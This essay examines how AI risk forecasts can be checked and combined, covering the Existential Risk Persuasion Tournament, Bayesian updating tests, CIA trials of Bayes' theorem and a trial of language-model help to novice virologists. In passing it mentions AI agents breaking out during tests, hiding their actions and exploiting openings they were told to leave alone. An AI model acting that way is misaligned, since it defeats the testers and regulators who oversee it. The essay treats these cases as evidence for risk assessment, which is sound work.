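In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their case is partly about what a government owes the people it restricts, but mostly about evidence. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and conclude that all three fail.

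One way to support a probability is to take a frequency from past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar, which is good enough to set a premium. Similar cases are harder to identify in politics. A Greek exit from the eurozone could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether its builders would lose control of it.

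More data on smaller harms might not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. The result is a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. But titotal advises against believing this estimate, because the pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the trend would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

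A forecaster could also rely on theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates the energy of impacts to their frequency. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need, based on guesses about the brain. These are much less reliable, and they don't cover loss of control.

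What remains is personal judgement. The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These were their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

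| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The probabilities given by an expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

The wording of the question can affect estimates even more than the choice of group. titotal quotes the tournament's report, in which college graduates put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their own estimate as "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million. At least one of those figures must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The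 experts and superforecasters did not take the second version, so nobody knows how much it would have changed their answers.

### A hundred million forecasts

If estimates vary this much, a government may not be able to choose among them by looking at forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that even if it did, ordinary records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They support the second argument with a thought experiment.

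Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, while G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. G therefore gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance, overstating the risk 10,000 times. How many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F gets the better score?

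The answer follows from comparing F's average advantage with the noise in the scores:

1. F and G behave differently only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly the size of the floor, 0.01, under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier rule it is roughly the floor squared, or 0.0001.
3. Averaged over all events, these advantages shrink by another factor of a hundred, to about 0.0001 and 0.000001.
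4. Chance also affects each score, with a variance of about 0.1. After *N* forecasts, the average score still has a random error of about √(0.1/*N*).
5. This error has to be smaller than F's advantage. That takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the premise that F and G predict different events. Most of the noise comes from the 99% of events on which they behave identically. If they predicted the same events, that noise would cancel, because their scores would differ only where G's floor applies. The number of events needed would then fall to roughly 100,000 under either rule, and about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%.

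Another test is to check the 1% forecasts alone rather than the average score. Suppose G gives 1% to 300 independent events that each have a true chance of one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them happens. If the true chance of each were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. So a few hundred forecasts can be enough to detect an exaggeration this large, and Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable".

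This doesn't make it possible to check whether extinction estimates are calibrated. Those 300 events would have to resemble extinction closely enough for G's habit to carry over, and no such set exists. Rejecting a floor of one in 10,000 by the same method would take about 30,000 events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Logarithmic scoring severely penalises a near-zero forecast if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster does best by leaning towards the top of her range. If she is torn equally between 1% and 0.01%, her best report is about 0.5%, fifty times the lower figure. They describe the incentive fairly, but this is a weak objection to the resulting estimate. Someone weighing expected harm should also use the average, since there is an even chance that the risk is 1%.

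Another approach, reciprocal scoring, avoids waiting for the outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In experiments on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, because there is little evidence to find and forecasters could easily copy the published medians from 2022. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who are leading advocates of forecasting, share part of this concern. They acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on accuracy is slow and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

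### Which questions the argument covers

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments can't avoid estimating these risks, and that refusing to use numbers only hides the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader of their essay objected that if the probabilities are unreliable, nobody can be confident in that prediction either. This is a good objection to their policy conclusion, but it doesn't weaken their argument about accuracy.

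The defenders also point out that analysts forecast nuclear escalation with almost no past cases. They argue that much of the benefit comes from identifying the warning signs and recording how each would change the estimate. They cite the run-up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when politicians and newspapers were contradicting one another. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion began.

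The Ukraine example shows how useful an updated probability can be when an event is weeks away and the outcome will soon be known. It is much weaker support for a forecast about 2100. The point about warning signs is less vulnerable to the criticism, because officials can debate a likelihood ratio without agreeing on a prior. A rule that triggers action at a probability of 30% is more exposed because it depends on the prior.

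Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects. These milestones are neither unique nor rare, and success in predicting some is evidence of skill at predicting others. Most of what a regulator needs to know when an incident occurs is more like these milestones than like extinction.

Questions about an AI system's abilities resolve quickly. An official who forecasts the results of dozens of tests a year can have a meaningful score within two or three years. The same is true of forecasts of common incidents, such as breakouts during testing, as long as she specifies in advance what counts as an incident.

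Serious harm is a difficult middle case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance each year to an AI incident causing more than $1 billion in damage. If her estimate were right, the chance of seeing no such incident would fall below 5% only after 59 years. She could learn faster by also forecasting smaller losses, or losses in separate industries, but one widely used model could cause losses in several industries at once, so those losses would not count as independent cases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Spread evenly over the years until then, a 50% chance is about 3% a year, so several years without such an event would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

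Questions that resolve cleanly may also be less relevant. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that estimate but note that the question defines parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think exam results are such a poor guide to real work that the forecast is nearly useless for policy. An official building her own track record also has to trade off how easily she can score a question against how much she wants the answer.

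Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to score. If an official estimates a 40% chance that a model will cause a major breach, and access is suspended as a result, nobody finds out whether the breach would have happened. If she counts such cases as non-breaches, she will seem to overestimate risks when her warnings work. The solution is to forecast the chance of a breach if access continues, and to score only the cases where it does. Even then, her record will mainly cover cases that seemed safe enough for access to continue.

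### How forecasters have done on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

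| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. This is only modest evidence that experts are the better guides to AI. If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given this set of outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the rapid improvement of language models is a common cause of all four outcomes. If they are treated as a single typical question, the factor is only about three.

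Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the crude rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success therefore doesn't prove that a trend line is the best forecast for AI.

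The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen also cost far more than they had predicted. An official who responded to the AI results by raising all her forecasts of technical progress would have made these errors worse.

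One of the tournament's aims was to learn whether accuracy on short-run questions could identify whose long-run estimates to trust. So far it can't, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records, and it equally weakens the case for citing superforecasters' low extinction estimates as the view of the more accurate group.

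More recent forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

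The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a small test. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those that at least one AI could already solve. The experts' forecasts were still wrong on the question as asked, but the reader's point is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about a benchmark without being equally wrong about AI.

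The panel's spring 2026 survey asked what the highest 80% time horizon measured by METR would be by the end of 2026. This is the length of the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of the panel's predictions, with more than seven months of the year remaining.

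These forecasts all missed in the same direction, as did the virology forecasts in the institute's biosecurity study. An official who takes her prior for a new capability from an expert panel therefore has good reason to raise it. If her records showed that capabilities given a 25% chance had arrived half the time, the odds in those forecasts would have been too low by a factor of three. Applying the same factor to a new forecast of 10% would give 25%. But a handful of related benchmark questions can't establish the factor that precisely. She should also keep checking it as more questions resolve, since the panel may correct itself.

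The adjustment applies to forecasts of capability. Forecasts of harm have no comparable record, and a capability that arrives early does not automatically bring the harm forward by the same amount. The fact that experts underestimated mathematics scores would therefore not justify an official in tripling her odds of catastrophe.

### A test that needs no outcomes

Observers can check whether someone is revising her probability consistently even when nobody knows whether the event will happen. A Bayesian's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects her probability to be higher on average next month, she already has a reason to raise it now.

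This is often put as a rule that she can't predict the direction of her next update, which is wrong. Recall the official who thought it 50% likely that a serious breakout had occurred last month, with a one-in-five chance that she would hear of it. She is 90% sure that she will hear nothing and lower her estimate to 44%. That predictable fall is balanced by a 10% chance of hearing a report and going to 100%:

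0.9 × 44.4% + 0.1 × 100% = 50%

Under this rule, the chance that her probability will ever rise *x*-fold is at most one in *x*. If she now gives a catastrophe a 1% probability, she must be at least 90% sure that her probability will never reach 10%.

People easily break this rule when they know that models will improve but change their estimates only once they see it happen. Suppose an official thinks it 80% likely that next year's models will be able to run a week-long intrusion unaided. She expects to put the chance of serious harm at 20% if they can and 5% if they can't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%. If she says 8%, she hasn't fully accounted for the improvement she already expects.

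Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone might put the probability of extinction at one in a million and say he would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI agent shut down a national power grid. If he gives that event a 2% chance, it alone contributes one in 50,000 to his estimate, which is 20 times his stated figure. His numbers therefore can't all be right, though this check can't establish the true risk of extinction.

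A forecaster's estimate of risk can rise steadily without being mistaken. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that a developer will release a powerful model for anyone to download, and a 12% chance of serious misuse if it does. Her estimate of the risk from the release is 9% now. It will probably climb to 12% as the release approaches, then fall as months pass without serious misuse. She can't justify expecting it to move from 9% to 50% merely because the release goes ahead as predicted.

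In nine months, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an eight and agriculture a nine. This could be a reasonable response to surprising progress. But if the next several surveys show further rises while AI improves roughly as the panel had forecast, surprising progress will not explain those rises.

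The philosopher Kevin Dorst does not accept the rule, arguing that it can be rational to expect one's beliefs to shift in a particular direction. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes his view. But for an official who has committed to Bayes' theorem, the rule follows mathematically.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give a statistical test of whether changes in a probability are consistent with Bayesian updating. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Roughly, if her probability keeps changing, she should also be getting closer to certainty.

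For example, before two coin tosses, the probability of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 100% or 0% after the second toss. Movement is 5/16 either way. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, so movement is 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

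Suppose an official's estimate of some risk rises from 10% to 30% and falls back to 10%, twice. Each change is 0.2, so her movement is 4 × 0.2², or 0.16. She began and ended at 10%, so her uncertainty hasn't fallen. A Bayesian who starts at 10% has a total expected movement of only 0.09 by the time she knows the answer.

There may be an innocent explanation for that, although it looks bad. She might have received a credible report of an autonomous attack, learned that a person was steering the agent, and then had the same thing happen again. A Bayesian who starts at 10% has up to a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there up to a seven-in-nine chance of returning to 10%. The probability of two such round trips can therefore be as high as 6.7%, so among 15 rational officials, one might well show this path. For three round trips the maximum is 1.7%, which is harder to attribute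 to chance.

Even that calculation is valid only for someone who chose the 10% and 30% marks in advance. Augenblick and Rabin give a limit that holds for any pattern of changes. With a prior of 10%, a Bayesian's total movement will exceed 1.8 at most 5% of the time, and a tighter calculation lowers this limit to 1.64. The official's total of 0.16 is far below that, and she would have to move between 10% and 30% about 41 times to fail on a single question.

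The test becomes useful when it covers many questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 19 paths like this one. They applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. On average, movement was 20% higher than it should have been, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, where prices combine many people's views of sporting events, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after the researchers removed trading noise.

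Too much movement in an official's probabilities suggests that she is overreacting to new evidence or forgetting her prior. Too little suggests that she is underreacting or clinging to her prior. She could make both errors at once. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people tend to read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. If she did the same, a run of trivial incidents would move her probabilities too far and a major incident would not move them far enough, and the two errors could partly cancel in the total movement.

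Useless forecasts can also pass the test. An official who says 10% every month passes whatever the true risk is, because her forecasts show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. Someone who realises that her original estimate was careless should correct it at once, even though the test will count the correction against her. The test therefore works best alongside ordinary scores on questions that do resolve. Both checks require officials to record their probabilities at regular intervals, including the months when nothing happens. Neither check is possible for verbal ratings such as Anthropic's, because the difference between "very low" and "low" is not a number that can be squared.

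## Do people judge evidence better with a formula or without one?

The psychologist Ward Edwards thought that people are reasonably good at judging a single piece of evidence but bad at combining many pieces. In one experiment, he and a colleague filled some bags with 60% blue poker chips and others with 60% red, then drew chips from one bag. Once they had drawn 25 more blue chips than red, the probability that the bag was mostly blue was more than 99.99% by Bayes' theorem, but people typically said 80% to 90%. Edwards called this underestimation conservatism. To correct it, he proposed a system, described in *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), in which people estimate a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence and a computer combines the ratios.

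### A machine to do the multiplying

*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) reports the main test, which the US Air Force funded. Edwards trained 34 students as military analysts in an imaginary 1975. They learned a 50-page history of the preceding decade, sat a two-hour exam and then worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites. Nearly all the reports were inconclusive. One, for example, was an estimate that Soviet paratroop units had grown by a fifth, based on the output of boot and parachute factories. The students compared each of five possible wars with peace, starting from odds of 5:1 in favour of peace.

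One group estimated likelihood ratios for the computer to combine. The other three groups did the combining in their heads and gave their answers as odds, as probabilities or as a fair price for insurance against each war. Edwards meant the insurance group to resemble the way commanders weighed evidence at the time. Converted to probabilities, the groups' typical conclusions about the same evidence were:

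| Computer combines likelihood ratios | People state odds | People state probabilities | People price insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% war | 80% | 82% | 66% |
| 50% war | 37% | 43% | 34% |
| 1% war | 8% | 11% | 13% |

The groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but the computer's conclusions were much firmer, which would be a fault if the evidence did not justify them. Edwards had invented the world, so it had no true outcome, and he acknowledged that he could not tell which group was closest to the right answer.

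A smaller experiment, by his student Lawrence Phillips, used pairs of letters for which the true likelihood ratios could be calculated. The odds calculated by computer were close to the correct ones, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, and were far more accurate than odds that people had judged directly. This is the best evidence for the formula. Results elsewhere were mixed. Edwards describes a team that found the computer method better in a simple bombing exercise but slightly worse in a more complicated one.

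His war scenarios also suited the method. He chose largely unrelated reports, for which multiplying ratios is safest, and he conceded that the method's advantage might shrink if one event led to another. AI incidents often share causes, as the three break-ins during Irregular's tests did.

Multiplying also compounds any consistent error in the ratios. Suppose all 60 reports in a scenario are worthless, but an analyst gives each a ratio of 1.1 because it sounds slightly ominous. The computer will then multiply the odds of war by about 300, taking them from 5:1 against to about 60:1 in favour. Someone who reads the same reports and dismisses them will do better, because the odds should have stayed at 5:1 against.

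The project's researchers first tried to estimate how probable each report was under each hypothesis, but found it impossible because trivial details kept changing the answer. A report that a cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied edelweiss is less probable than one that mentions only candied flowers, whether or not war is coming. Such details cancel out when one probability is divided by the other. An official may therefore find it easier to judge directly that a report is 20 times as likely if a model has some ability than to estimate that the report has a 40% probability if the model has the ability and 2% if it doesn't.

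The other lesson came from a follow-up with 11 of the students, some of whom could see the running probability while they estimated the ratios. Their conclusions moved only about two-thirds as far from the starting point (on a logarithmic scale) as those of students who couldn't see it. The students who could see it seem to have adjusted their ratios to get a total they found reasonable. A regulator could avoid this by having one person judge the evidence and another keep the total.

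### The CIA's trials

The CIA began studying the method in 1967. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explains that it appeals to an agency that has to warn of attacks because an analyst who judges only the latest report doesn't have to keep defending the position she took last month.

A real test came in August 1969, when several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes how six CIA analysts then estimated the probability of an attack in September. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 85%, and they revised them by intuition every week. They also pooled a list of each week's relevant events, and each analyst estimated how probable every event was if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. Applying Bayes' theorem to those estimates gave each analyst a second series of probabilities.

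The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had stayed below the intuitive one all month, so an official would have done better to rely on the calculation. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, the calculation was worse.

This is weak evidence, because any method that tended to give reassuring answers would have passed the same test. The question also had a deadline, so an analyst who began at 25%, ignored all the news and assumed the same risk each day should have reached about 6.5% with a week of September left. A fair comparison would have included that calculation as a third series.

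Fisk makes a more modest and more convincing claim, that the experiment showed how each analyst weighed the evidence. Analysts had been accusing one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. After the experiment, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another had taken it as a strong sign of peace. Fisk calls this "a kind of accounting system for intelligence analysis". Such a record would be useful even if the resulting probabilities were no more accurate.

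Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how CIA analysts regularly used the Bayesian method between 1974 and 1976 to estimate the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet war and another Arab-Israeli war. Each analyst submitted relevant evidence, a coordinator merged the submissions into one list, and each analyst then rated the whole list alone. In one simplified example, an Israeli minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. An analyst thinks the minister would be 99% likely to say this if Israel planned an attack and 80% likely if it did not, so her estimate of the probability of such a plan rises from 10% to 12%.

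As in Edwards' experiments, the calculated probabilities moved away from 50% faster and further than the analysts' own opinions. Many analysts found this unsettling, though most later said they agreed with the result. When the published charts named the analyst behind each line, a few analysts chose their ratings to produce the probability they wanted. In response, the office made the lines anonymous and added a separate chart where analysts could record their hunches under their own names.

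Readers liked the reports, but the office kept the method only as a supplement to ordinary analysis. Schweitzer gives several reasons. The reports were at least three days old when they went out, which is too slow for a crisis. The method also needed a steady flow of evidence and clear, mutually exclusive answers, and many important questions about foreign governments have neither. Perhaps most damaging, none of the feared wars broke out during the studies, so the method had predicted only non-events. Zlotnick had foreseen this difficulty. Warning systems exist to catch rare surprises, so an agency may need many years of trials to find out whether one works.

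An AI regulator would face some of the same obstacles, although computers have removed most of the delay. Zlotnick describes a further problem, which he calls causal evidence. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst who applied the formula mechanically might raise the probability of missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if they were on their way, and overlook that the warning might also have deterred the Soviet leaders. Similarly, a developer that announces tighter controls on its agents may be revealing that it has a problem and also making a breakout less likely. Zlotnick suggests asking what the odds would be after the announcement if they had been even before it. The answer can serve as the likelihood ratio, but it reintroduces the direct judgement that the method was supposed to avoid.

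Zlotnick also warns that a vague alternative hypothesis can be reinterpreted to fit any amount of evidence. As a large country threatens a small one, analysts may come to read "no invasion" as "severe pressure but no invasion". Troop movements then fit both hypotheses and no longer change their probabilities. Similarly, an official who gradually reinterprets "the agents are under control" as "the agents break out but do no harm" would stop learning from breakouts. Writing down the hypotheses at the start makes such a shift in meaning easier to notice. He adds that all these problems also affect ordinary analysis, where they are harder to see.

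### Too little or too much?

Edwards' machine was a remedy for people who revise too little, but later research found that people often revise too much. According to Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, people mostly underreact in experiments where they infer which of several possibilities is true, but mostly overreact in surveys about the economy, especially when they are forecasting far ahead or when the quantity being forecast tends to return to normal quickly.

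The difference does not seem to come only from the kind of people or information. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring a hidden state and overreacted when forecasting an outcome. If this carries over to AI, an official who reads about a break-in may adjust their estimate too little for whether models have the ability and too much for whether a disaster will follow within the year.

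The strength of the evidence explains part of the variation. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence because they know which way to revise their estimates but not how far. They found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. The poker chip results also fit the pattern, since a surplus of 25 chips is extremely strong evidence.

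A formula corrects an official's mistakes in combining reports, but if she misjudges the reports themselves, it can make the result worse. Suppose she gives ten trivial reports a ratio of 1.5 each when each deserves 1.1. Starting from 5%, she should reach 12%, but the formula takes her to 75%. She can also underrate a strong report. If she gives a ratio of 8 to a report that deserves 20, the formula takes her from 30% to 77% instead of 90%.

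The obvious precaution is to limit how far unimportant reports can move the estimate, for example by giving them a likelihood ratio of exactly one unless somebody can explain why it should be higher. Edwards similarly told his students that most reports mean nothing and that even a ratio of two should be rare. For strong evidence, counting how often a result occurs is better than relying on an impression. An official who knows how often harmless models produce a given test result has one of the two probabilities needed for the likelihood ratio.

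### Formulas fitted to past outcomes

The largest body of evidence for formulas comes from psychology and medicine. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as which patients would respond to treatment, with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did at least as well in nearly all the studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

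Most of these rules took their weights from past cases with known outcomes, so their success doesn't show that an AI regulator should also trust a formula. An official's likelihood ratios come from her own judgement. Bayes' theorem ensures that she combines them consistently, which clinicians may well fail to do with their evidence, but it can't supply the information that a parole board's rule gets from thousands of former prisoners.

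The CIA's experience shows how much this matters. Schweitzer calls identifying military units from photographs a "perfect" application of Bayes' theorem. For example, ten tanks might be visible in 90% of motorised rifle battalions and 10% of infantry units. Analysts first guessed these percentages and later improved them by studying units whose identity they knew, but nobody could do the same for evidence such as a speech by an Israeli minister.

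AI questions divide in a similar way. Testers can run the same exercise hundreds of times and record when an agent breaks the rules, so they could build a statistical rule to predict misbehaviour in tests. The clinical studies give good reason to expect that rule to beat a tester's hunch. There are no such records for AI systems causing mass casualties. Questions about technical progress fall in between. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple trend line, a result much like Meehl's.

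In 1979, Robyn Dawes showed that a rule can often beat experts even if it gives every relevant factor the same weight. This partly gets around the shortage of data, because nobody has to estimate the weights from past cases. A regulator could list half a dozen warning signs, such as a model hiding its actions or exploiting openings it was told to leave alone, and count how many are present. But someone still has to choose the right signs, and Dawes needed known outcomes to show that his rules worked.

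Meehl himself recognised that a formula predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema on Friday should be overruled if he has just broken his leg. An AI equivalent might be learning that a developer had accidentally switched off its filters. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warn in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. A regulator that allows overrides should therefore record them and check later whether they helped.

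### Frequent revisions and exact numbers

Forecasting tournaments are closer to an official's work, because participants revise probabilities of one-off political events as news arrives. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions over four years. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

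An official can still be right to make a large change. People who made small changes also tended to start with better forecasts, so they had less to correct. Most political news is weak evidence, whereas the Hugging Face break-in justified a move from 30% to 90% on the narrow question of ability. The lesson is to review the estimate regularly, since someone who revises it only after a scandal will miss most of the evidence.

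Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the best forecasters seldom worked through Bayes' theorem explicitly, even though many were comfortable with mathematics. They had absorbed its main idea and revised their estimates in proportion to the strength of the evidence. These findings support stating numbers and revising them often more strongly than they support calculating each revision.

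Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts to the probability categories that common phrases express, including those that US intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Fine distinctions, such as the one between 10% and 15%, were therefore informative.

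Words are even less suitable for recording changes. On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so an official could move from 6% to 18% without changing her wording, even though that move requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Moving from 19% to 21% would change the wording but requires a ratio of only 1.13. However, the tournament questions mostly resolved within months, and no comparable test shows that people can usefully distinguish a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 0.2% chance.

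### A laboratory trial and its forecasters

In one AI case, researchers recorded what people expected, what happened and how much those people then changed their minds. Language models had done so well on written virology tests that many experts feared they would help novices make viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether this happens in a real laboratory.

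The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to have ordinary internet access and 77 to also have the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody received a protocol. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people would complete three tasks needed to build a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

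Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecasts and the actual success rates were:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

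The virologists did worst, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* found similar optimism outside AI. People had unrealistic hopes for a trial that used communications technology to make politicians more responsive.

How far the result should have moved them depends on the proposition. If 27% of novices with language models could do all three tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. The trial is therefore very strong evidence against the view that these novices would often succeed under these conditions.

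The trial provides much less evidence about how much the models helped. The median forecasts imply that models would slightly more than double the success rate. In the trial, they multiplied it by an estimated 0.79, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling remains possible. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. By a rough calculation that uses the best-fitting unaided success rate in each case, nine successes split this way are about three times as likely if models make no difference as if they more than double the success rate. An official who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should have lowered the probability of the second from 50% to about 25%.

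The rest of the data suggests that language models helped. People with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence, in a Bayesian model. They estimate that language models multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that language models help at all. This analysis indicates a probable modest benefit, although the headline result was "no significant difference". It calls for some caution because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded, but it uses far more of the evidence.

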